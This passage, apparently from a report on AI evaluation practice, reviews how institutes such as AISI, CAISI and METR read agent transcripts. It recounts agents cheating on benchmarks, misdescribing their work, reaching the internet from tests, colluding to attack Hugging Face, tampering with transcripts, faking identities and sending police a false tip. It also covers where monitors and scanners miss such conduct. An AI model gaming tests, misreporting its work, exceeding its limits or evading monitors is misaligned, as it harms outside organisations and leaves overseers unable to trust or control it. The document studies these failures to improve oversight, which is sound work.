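Existing reporting standards already ask for some of the missing information. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI evaluations, calls for the rubric, a specification of the judge and an account of its quality control. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for chemical and biological tests, asks how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualified them and how the evaluators recruited them. Together with the gaps above, they suggest a short list for security papers:

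- How many outputs people checked, how the team chose them, and how many labels rest on an AI model alone. Evertz and colleagues found unvalidated AI labels in about a fifth of the papers they reviewed.
- How many reviewers there were, how many of them labelled each item, and whether they worked on the project. Many of the code review studies omitted even the first number.
- What experience qualified the reviewers for this material, such as having written exploits of the kind under test. Most of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had no stated criterion.
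- The full rubric, with the source of any severity scale. Only 14 of the 36 safety benchmarks that graded severity justified their levels.
- How often reviewers agreed before they discussed anything, and all four counts comparing the judge with the human labels. The code review survey found that many papers omitted the first and that most of those with an AI judge gave no comparison with experts.
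- Where the individual labels are stored, so that others can recompute the agreement. The team behind *Latent Safety Probes* had to withdraw its result because it had lost them.

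## Reading agent transcripts at evaluation institutes

Papers rarely describe how people read agents' transcripts, but two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart CAISI, have published detailed accounts of their methods. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* gives the main reason to read transcripts: a pass rate shows how often an agent fails, but not why. An agent can fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, because its safety training makes it refuse, or because a tool in the test environment doesn't work. Only a lack of skill is evidence that the model would be of little use to an attacker.

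Passes can also be misleading. CAISI found that agents had read the flag for one Cybench task in a configuration file that contained it by accident. Two agents with the same pass rate may also behave very differently, for instance if one misreports its progress.

Some faults are obvious to anyone who opens the transcripts. Kouremetis, of the company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks for *Every Model Cheats* (2026). Under the standard prompt, Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 runs within six messages, and 13 runs contained no tool calls. Counting these runs as ordinary failures would have made the model look like a weak hacker, so Kouremetis excluded all of Grok's runs under that prompt.

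### What 6,390 transcripts contained

In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, Wynne and Ududec (2025) studied nine models on 71 of AISI's private hacking tasks, which range from novice to expert level. The models dated from February 2024 to May 2025 and came from two developers, called A and B in the study. Each model attempted each task ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts in total. Many ran to more than 10,000 words. If the transcripts averaged 10,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,300 hours to read them all, or roughly two years of full-time work.

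The researchers therefore began with a sample, reading failed runs from ten tasks to look for bugs and for signs that a model could have done better with different instructions or software. Based on what they noticed, they measured how long the transcripts were and how often each model used each tool, searched for phrases such as apologies, and had GPT-4.1 check individual messages for particular statements, such as a claim that the task can't be solved.

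The most serious fault concerned a model labelled B4. About 30 percent of its transcripts were some 800 messages long, and in those, 95 percent of the model's messages were a version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this apology through the tool for submitting flags, which marked it wrong and let the run continue. B4 called that tool 60,000 times over 710 attempts. All of these runs counted as failed break-ins in the pass rate.

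The effect on B4's score depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks. AISI counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds. If B4 had refused 30 percent of the time on every task, each task would still have had about seven real attempts, and the score would have changed little. If it had refused on every attempt at some tasks and never on others, about 21 of the 71 tasks would have had no real attempts. The refusals seem to have been concentrated like this, at least on hard tasks, because B4 hardly used its main tools on seven of ten tasks that no model solved. Wynne and Ududec conclude that they can't comment on whether B4 could solve tasks it never attempted.

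Other models gave up more gradually. After an initial attempt, B1, B2 and B3 began to declare the task impossible, ask for more information or give instructions to an imaginary user. On the ten unsolved tasks, GPT-4.1 found such statements in 20 to 60 percent of their messages. These models also called a tool in fewer than 75 percent of their messages, although every message was supposed to include a call. Whenever a call was missing, the agent software inserted a request to continue, which used up some of the model's limited working context. Two of developer A's models hardly used their reasoning mode even though the researchers had set it to high. A different prompt or agent design might have raised the scores of all these models, but the study didn't test that.

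The counts are more reliable than the AI scans. Wynne and Ududec spot-checked GPT-4.1's answers but did not measure its error rate, and they treat the results as accurate for readability. They also acknowledge that their manual reading needed a tighter protocol, with a fixed way of choosing transcripts and recording their contents. Without one, they could use the reading to identify what to look for, but not to establish how common it was.

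The choice of measure also affects the results. A keyword search found a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31 percent of transcripts from B5, one of the newest models, but the scans flagged a negligible share of its messages. The scans covered fewer tasks, and in a run of several hundred messages, a single warning is enough for the transcript to be counted but adds very little to the share of messages flagged.

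Cost limited the scans. GPT-4.1 read each message separately, once for each statement, because it was less reliable when given whole transcripts. Ten scans of 90 failed runs cost about £300. The full set is 71 times larger, so scanning all of it would have cost up to about £21,000, though probably less because successful runs are shorter. That is far cheaper than paying a skilled reader for two years, but still expensive enough that evaluators have to choose what to look for.

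### CAISI's search for undeserved passes

At first, Wynne and Ududec read only failed runs, so they were likely to find reasons why a score was too low. CAISI looked for scores that were too high. *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) reports what CAISI's AI reviewers found in transcripts that the institute had already collected for other purposes. Hamin and Edelman divide evaluation cheating into solution contamination, in which the agent obtains the answer from somewhere it shouldn't, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automated scorer without doing the task.

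| Benchmark | How agents passed | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | Brought the server down without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix real bugs in open-source software. Five models each attempted 498 tasks once, and CAISI found two passes of the first kind and five of the second among the roughly 2,490 runs, so the percentages are based on very few cases. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer counted this as a success. Several models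 found the same loopholes in particular tasks, so the 4.8 percent partly reflects which tasks the benchmark includes.

All four figures are lower bounds. People confirmed each successful cheat that CAISI reports, so few are likely to be false alarms, but its AI reviewers may have missed others, and CAISI doesn't estimate how many. The percentages are also shares of all runs, including failed ones, but someone relying on the pass rate needs to know what share of the passes came from cheating. If agents passed 20 percent of their CVE-Bench runs, for example, successful cheating in 4.8 percent of all runs would account for 24 percent of the passes.

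A later audit of Cybench by Kouremetis found far more cheating. When models weren't told not to cheat, they passed 41.5 percent of runs on average but only 26.1 percent without cheating, so 37 percent of passes involved it. Kouremetis compares this with CAISI's 0.3 percent, but CAISI's figure is a share of all runs. As a share of all runs, Kouremetis's figure is about 15 percent, still roughly fifty times higher. Newer models probably explain part of the gap, since only o3 and GPT-5, the more recent and capable agents in CAISI's logs, had succeeded by finding answers online. The agents in the later audit also read flag files from the evaluation's own infrastructure. CAISI's low rate came from older models in one setup, and evaluators shouldn't assume it still holds.

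Even in CAISI's older transcripts, attempts to cheat failed much more often than they succeeded. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their task attempts, but no guess was right. Some agents edited their local copy of a target's source code to remove its protections, which had no effect on the real target. Others changed the tests that would grade their code, but the scoring system restored the original tests before grading.

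### How CAISI reviews transcripts

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a repeated cycle of AI detection and human reading. The cycle starts with AI reviewers that deliberately flag too much. Their criteria can be very simple, such as flagging any internet search or any successful solution that differs from the expected one. A person can dismiss a false alarm but is unlikely to read a transcript that the AI reviewers didn't flag.

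CAISI staff then read the flagged transcripts. The AI reviewers cite the relevant messages by number, so staff can go straight to them. This saves a lot of time, but someone who reads only those messages may miss an earlier one that changes their meaning. The check is also not blind, because staff know the AI reviewers flagged the run.

The staff use what they learn to revise the rubric. Transcripts on which the AI reviewers disagree are especially useful because they often reveal an unclear rule. For each benchmark, the rubric lists known kinds of cheating, with examples of what counts and what doesn't, and has an "other" category for anything new. A separate mark records whether the cheating led directly to the pass. CAISI also stores the human labels and checks later versions of the system against them to see whether a new rule has broken something that used to work. However, a rubric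 repeatedly adjusted to fit the same cases will look better on those cases than on new ones.

AI reviewers also need information that the transcript may not contain. They struggled to tell whether an agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the original score. On hacking tasks, they often mistook a legitimate solution for a shortcut because designers hide flags in many different ways. CAISI gave them the intended solutions, such as competition write-ups and reference exploits, and reports that the reviewers' reliability improved significantly, without giving figures. This is another reason for benchmark builders to pay for reference solutions. In benchmarks such as ExploitGym, many tasks have no known exploit, so reviewers often have to work without a reference solution.

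In the final system, three AI models read each transcript. According to CAISI, each model gives a justification and a confidence from 1 to 10 for every kind of cheating it detects, and the published results include detections with an average confidence of at least 5. Averaging protects against one model's occasional mistakes, but it can also discard a subtle case that only one model caught. For example, scores of 10, 2 and 2 average 4.7, so that detection would be left out.

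The review also exposed faults in CAISI's instructions. CAISI had never told agents that they couldn't look up walkthroughs on Cybench, or that they had to use the specified flaw on CVE-Bench. In many of the cases in its table, agents therefore broke no stated rule, though their actions still made the scores misleading. One existing rule was too strict because it barred agents from looking up any additional information about a CVE-Bench flaw, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code. CAISI rewrote the rules, and its AI reviewers raised fewer false alarms when given the new version. It has also restricted internet access on its coding and hacking tests.

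Clear rules reduce cheating but don't end it. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest prompt listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. CAISI recommends that evaluators enforce the rules as well as state them. People can find and remove the affected runs afterwards if violations are rare, while an automated judge can check for common violations during scoring and mark those runs as failures.

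### How to check an AI reviewer

CAISI's human readers confirmed positive findings, but an evaluator also needs to know what the AI reviewers miss. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a joint paper by staff of AISI, CAISI, RAND and other organisations, explains how to find out. The steps include defining the question, reading transcripts, building a detector, validating it and using the results. The detector, which the paper calls a scanner, can be a simple text search or an AI model with a rubric.

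The paper's examples use Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with Meridian Labs. The tool can apply scanners to thousands of transcripts in parallel, as AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains. Its ready-made scanners look for refusals, signs that a model knows someone is testing it, and attempts to use commands that the test environment lacks. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that the American institute helped shape the tool's features.

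Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts in full before building any scanner. These can be chosen at random, but some runs deserve particular attention. A model that succeeds in very few steps, or solves a hard task but fails easier ones, may have taken a shortcut. A run that stopped at the message limit may point to faulty tools or a badly designed task. It also helps to read transcripts from tasks that the same model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

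To validate a scanner, the evaluator runs it and draws a stratified sample of its results. The sample should include passes, failures, uncertain results and every category in the rubric. If the scanner reports only positive detections, people must also read some of the transcripts it didn't flag, to estimate how often it misses the behaviour it is meant to detect. When the behaviour is rare, such a sample may contain no examples. Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broader scanner, such as one that flags any internet use, and having people sort its results.

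The people who label the sample should not know the scanner's verdicts or the result the researcher expects. One careful person may be enough for a factual matter, such as whether a command ran, but judgements about harm need several people. Researchers who check their own scanner should read the transcripts in random order. If they later switch AI models, they should validate the whole setup again, because the new model may interpret the rubric differently.

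The paper's own example shows how hard it is to follow all this advice. The researchers wanted to know whether refusals explained an unexpectedly low score on hacking tasks. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, so they built an AI scanner with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 labelled samples, the scanner had an F1 of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the correct category 99 percent of the time.

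Those figures are probably too optimistic for new transcripts. A researcher on the project labelled the samples, on the grounds that refusal is fairly objective. But when the team reviewed the results, they found that some agents had abandoned tasks by claiming they were unsolvable. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this, which suggests that the category isn't entirely objective. The team then tested the revised scanner on the same validation set rather than on new cases. The paper also names the scanner's model as GPT-5 in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, so it's unclear which model produced the score.

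Refusals are also easy to detect, since most are explicit and an agent has no reason to disguise them. Cheating is harder to detect because a scanner has to distinguish a clever solution from an illegitimate one. Dubois and colleagues list several open questions, including how large a validation sample should be and how quickly scanners become less reliable as transcripts get longer.

Length is already a practical problem. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a newer tool, built by AISI on top of Inspect Scout, on an AI research task in which a group of agents produced almost 13 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours to read them. Transect shows the recorded events, each agent's activity and the labels assigned by an AI model on one timeline, and lets a reviewer trace each label back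 to the messages it is based on. Pilditch and colleagues warn that AI assistance leaves reviewers many choices in how they analyse a run, so two teams could reach different conclusions from the same transcript. Transect saves the settings in a reusable file so that others can at least repeat the analysis.

### Attempts to cheat in AISI's hacking tests

In July 2026, AISI reported its own search for cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks in which an agent must find a flag by hacking a simulated system. All five tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to. Each model made 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the same rates from AISI's chart:

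| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rates correspond to between 37 and 67 runs per model, and the differences between OpenAI's three models are small enough to be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks that training methods matter more. Common tactics included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. One task was impossible because AISI had misconfigured it, and an agent working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure.

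These figures aren't comparable with those in CAISI's table, because AISI counts attempts to cheat and CAISI counts successful cheating. The two institutes also define cheating differently. CAISI asks whether the agent's method made the score misleading, while AISI asks whether the agent took a shortcut that was outside the task's scope or against its rules. An agent that finds an answer online when nobody has forbidden it clearly cheats by CAISI's definition, but whether it cheats by AISI's depends on how the reviewer understands the task's scope.

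AISI used an AI monitor to find attempts to cheat. The monitor read each run's reasoning and actions and labelled both the whole run and individual steps. AISI revised it several times to reduce false positives, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified, to estimate the share it would miss. The published account doesn't give that share. Because the monitor may have missed some cases, AISI calls its reported cheating rates lower bounds.

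People can supply that test only with cheating they have noticed, so the monitor may do well on the examples and still miss forms of cheating that are hard for both people and models to see. Adding more examples wouldn't fix this. The term "lower bound" is also accurate only if false positives are rare. If AISI's monitor wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest runs, those errors alone would add nearly two percentage points to each model's rate. CAISI's figures are less vulnerable to this problem because people confirmed every case.

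People make the final decision on the scores AISI publishes. AISI says that it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated the results. It can't guarantee this, because reviewers don't know about the cases they missed. AISI doesn't say whether people read every transcript or only some. It accepts that manual reading and AI monitoring may become less effective as models improve.

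A reviewer has to check the commands an agent ran as well as its explanation of them, which is not reliable on its own. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time and often presented it as allowed. Their written reasoning was little better as evidence. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87 percent of its cheating actions, because the model itself determines when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the violation in 40 percent of cases.

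Even an experienced reader can be convinced by a model's inaccurate account of its work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offered a tempting shortcut. An automated grader marked some runs as cheating, but peralice skimmed them, found the model's account convincing and suspected a bug in the grader. A closer look showed that the grader was right. The model had described its solution with numbers that differed materially from those in its code. If the team had used the first reading as the human label, it would have counted the grader's correct verdicts as false positives.

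Newer models seem to cheat less on some tests. The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA reports that in a December 2026 evaluation by the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes 0.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1 percent of the time. But some models may behave better when they recognise a test. On one of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent when the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. These results come from a couple of days' work and peralice calls them tentative, but they suggest that a low cheating rate in an obvious test may not hold in ordinary use.

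### How one ruling changed METR's estimate

Once reviewers have found cheating, someone must decide how to score it. That decision usually matters little when cheating is rare, but it can have a very large effect when cheating is concentrated in the hardest tasks. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, faced this problem when estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on general software tasks, not security tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

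METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
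|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of handling these runs rests on a doubtful assumption. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, when it may have just taken an easier route. Counting them as successes treats stealing an answer as programming skill, and produces a figure far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving them out assumes that exclusion is neutral, but it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the confidence interval becomes so wide.

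METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other test results supplied by OpenAI. Because METR had worked under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

The choice is even harder in a security evaluation, because breaking into a system by an unexpected route is part of the skill being tested. An agent that finds an unintended flaw in the target may have shown a lot of hacking ability, while one that downloads a published flag has shown little. ExploitGym therefore reports all captured flags as well as those captured through the intended flaw.

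## Investigations of evaluations that went wrong

The kind of cheating METR had to score distorts a test's result but usually does no damage outside the test. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and at AISI also acted against real organisations and people, and Anthropic found similar cases among its own old transcripts. The investigations that followed are the best public evidence of what happens when nobody watches a run, and of how much reviewers can work out afterwards. They can't show how often human review works, because attacks that nobody notices produce no reports and attacks that a reviewer stops early rarely do. Most of the accounts also come from the organisation whose test went wrong.

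### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal service that supplied software packages, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score.

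OpenAI's technical report on the incident links the misbehaviour closely to the impossible tasks. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22 percent), but those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Evaluators usually check that tasks have solutions to make scoring fair, but here the check might also have prevented much of the misbehaviour. The benchmark's builders estimated that a larger share of tasks, 30 to 40 percent, are impossible. The two figures are compatible if agents solved some of the tasks counted as impossible through flaws they weren't meant to use.

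Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about a different intrusion, by agents into OpenAI's own systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. By then it was 20 July, nine days after the first breach.

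### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had seven agreed questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark itself had contributed.

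Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a million tokens takes about 50 hours to read. Even if every transcript had been only that long, one person would have needed about 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. Three people reading for ten hours on each of the six days would have finished three transcripts and part of a fourth.

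The investigators used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. These agents often directed large teams of other agents and picked out passages for people to inspect. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free model time, or roughly $300 per transcript, though METR took no payment for the work. The agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis. At 500 words a page, one person would need more than 33 hours to read it all, without checking any of it against the transcripts.

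OpenAI also chose which records the investigators saw. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample was useful for learning how the attack worked, but not for estimating what share of the agents joined in, because agents that stayed out would seldom appear. Wijk and colleagues pointed out the gaps in an early version of their report. OpenAI then invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some transcripts they already had. They used these to establish that over 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack.

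The investigators also tested whether the new set of transcripts was complete. They drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity, although most of the transcripts had small gaps. Any outside reviewer could ask for a similar test when the company under investigation selects the records. The test doesn't cover the tens of thousands of agents that never found the board, so the investigation can't show how many of those misbehaved in other ways.

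### An analyst that had taken part in the attack

GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the problems with using GPT-5.6 Sol as their analyst.

The investigators expect that the AI they used for analysis made errors they never caught. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The results also depended heavily on the criteria. Under narrow criteria, at least 20 percent of the agents under investigation had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates using looser, broader criteria were around 50 percent.

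The model's summaries also tended to be sympathetic, because it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless description. The summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to look at the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. This second opinion, from the same model, made the account less accurate. Earlier experiments found a similar weakness in automated judges, several of which made the same mistakes.

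The investigators' third worry is that the model may have misled them deliberately. During the incident it had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was out of bounds, and reading those agents' messages might have encouraged it to do so again. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies, but they aren't confident that they would have. Their checks were poorly suited to finding lies because people mostly inspected passages the model had selected, which can expose a misreading of those passages but not a decision to leave others out.

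The investigators replied that they could not have done a similar investigation without AI in the time they had, and the arithmetic supports this. They also thought that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors. Some critics still found it unacceptable to rely on a model that had taken part, and argued that the method would fail badly if models really were colluding.

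That objection is strongest for the questions about reasoning and concealment, where the investigators relied on the model to find the relevant passages. It is weaker for the order of events, because OpenAI and Hugging Face have server records that don't depend on anyone's reading of a transcript. Using another developer's model would have removed this conflict, although OpenAI might not have let a rival's model read the reasoning of an unreleased one. The investigators could also have estimated what the model missed by testing it on transcripts that people had already read in full, including some with known deception. However, a model that recognised the test might have behaved better during it.

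Outside reviewers and OpenAI also reached different conclusions on two points. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of some transcripts, while OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both could be right if they mean different logs. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already convinced that their tasks had no solution. Hundreds of agents took part, so some may have wanted answers and others information about the scorer. But the two teams explained the motive differently even though both could read the agents' written reasoning.

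### Limits on scope and publication

Critics also objected to how much of the review OpenAI controlled. The agreement ruled out examining whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The review covered events only up to 13 July, so it left out the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which had triggered the alert.

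OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version. It allowed at most thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, though the private version had contained over 100, so the investigators paraphrased others. In return, they negotiated a safeguard: a statement at the top of their report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explicit note. They state that it had not. This makes the redactions less worrying, provided readers trust the investigators' judgement of what was important. OpenAI also let them return twice for more data, which a company determined to hide something would probably not have done.

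Wijk and colleagues describe another pressure that the statement doesn't cover. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who need companies' permission for future investigations have a reason to soften the wording of their reports.

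The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response, so the outside investigators did not assess why staff had failed to stop the agents earlier. No safeguard on redaction could make up for this narrow scope, and the main evidence on why staff did not act sooner comes from OpenAI.

### Warnings that people saw

OpenAI staff had seen several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet when it wasn't allowed to. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

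On 4 July the agents' activity made the service unavailable. After finding that agents had gained administrator control of it, responders took it offline and rebuilt it with some of the weaknesses removed. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detection and response hadn't understood the significance of the message board.

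Missing monitoring explains only part of the failure. OpenAI already used AI models to check the written reasoning of other models for signs of misconduct, but it had focused on its staff's coding agents rather than research runs such as these. The tests also ran without protections that OpenAI uses in its products, including a mode in which another model reviews risky actions before they happen.

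OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents first reached the internet early on 8 July and first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers just over three days later. But OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for, and it gives no false alarm rate. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 percent of 20,000 runs, staff would receive 200 false alerts. Someone who had dismissed most of those might also dismiss the real one, much as the on-call staff did in June.

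OpenAI has also changed how staff should respond to alerts. The system pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas the June run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The change may matter more than better detection, because the responders in June had already found the message board. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

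### AISI's incident of 28 July

AISI had a similar failure two weeks later, in a much smaller test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

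The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected the traffic, but the institute had nothing designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and admits it didn't reconsider the decision quickly enough as newer models became more capable.

People outside AISI limited the damage. The project's maintainer refused the change, although the agent had created fake identities to vouch for it. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduces part of AISI's technical report, which shows that another outsider publicly warned that the code contained malware. This person had no transcript and recognised the attack from the code alone. The agent denied the claim and used a second account to support the denial, so the warning came before AISI stopped the run.

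AISI had only 122 runs, so it could review all of them with automated scans and expert reading. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the tenth was one of 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, 9 out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 35 percent for Mythos 5. But they weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI therefore can't say how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere.

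Even with a complete set of transcripts, AISI could not be certain when the agent realised that its actions affected real people, and it described its early analysis as mixed. Closer study took much longer than the emergency response. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines the nine Mythos 5 runs, appeared alongside an independent report on 23 October, almost three months after AISI shut the test down.

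### What Anthropic's searches missed

Anthropic found its own incidents by searching old transcripts. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and left the search to AI agents so that it could disclose quickly.

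That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic staff found them in August because they had to gather records for METR's outside investigation, whose investigators had not yet read anything. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A more accurate AI reviewer would not have found it, because the search had never covered those transcripts.

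Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring but a weak test, because a search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like. The reviewer again came from the same model family as the agents it reviewed. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

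In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and considers the cases found so far to have had minimal impact.

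In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Its assignment was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't find out for more than two months, and that the tip doesn't seem to have diverted police resources. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

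Such a case is easy to miss in a search for break-ins because the agent had permission to use websites, and filling in a form is ordinary for it. A reviewer has to notice what the form is for. A person would probably have seen the problem at once in the transcript or, better, when someone proposed letting a model make up tasks on random live pages.

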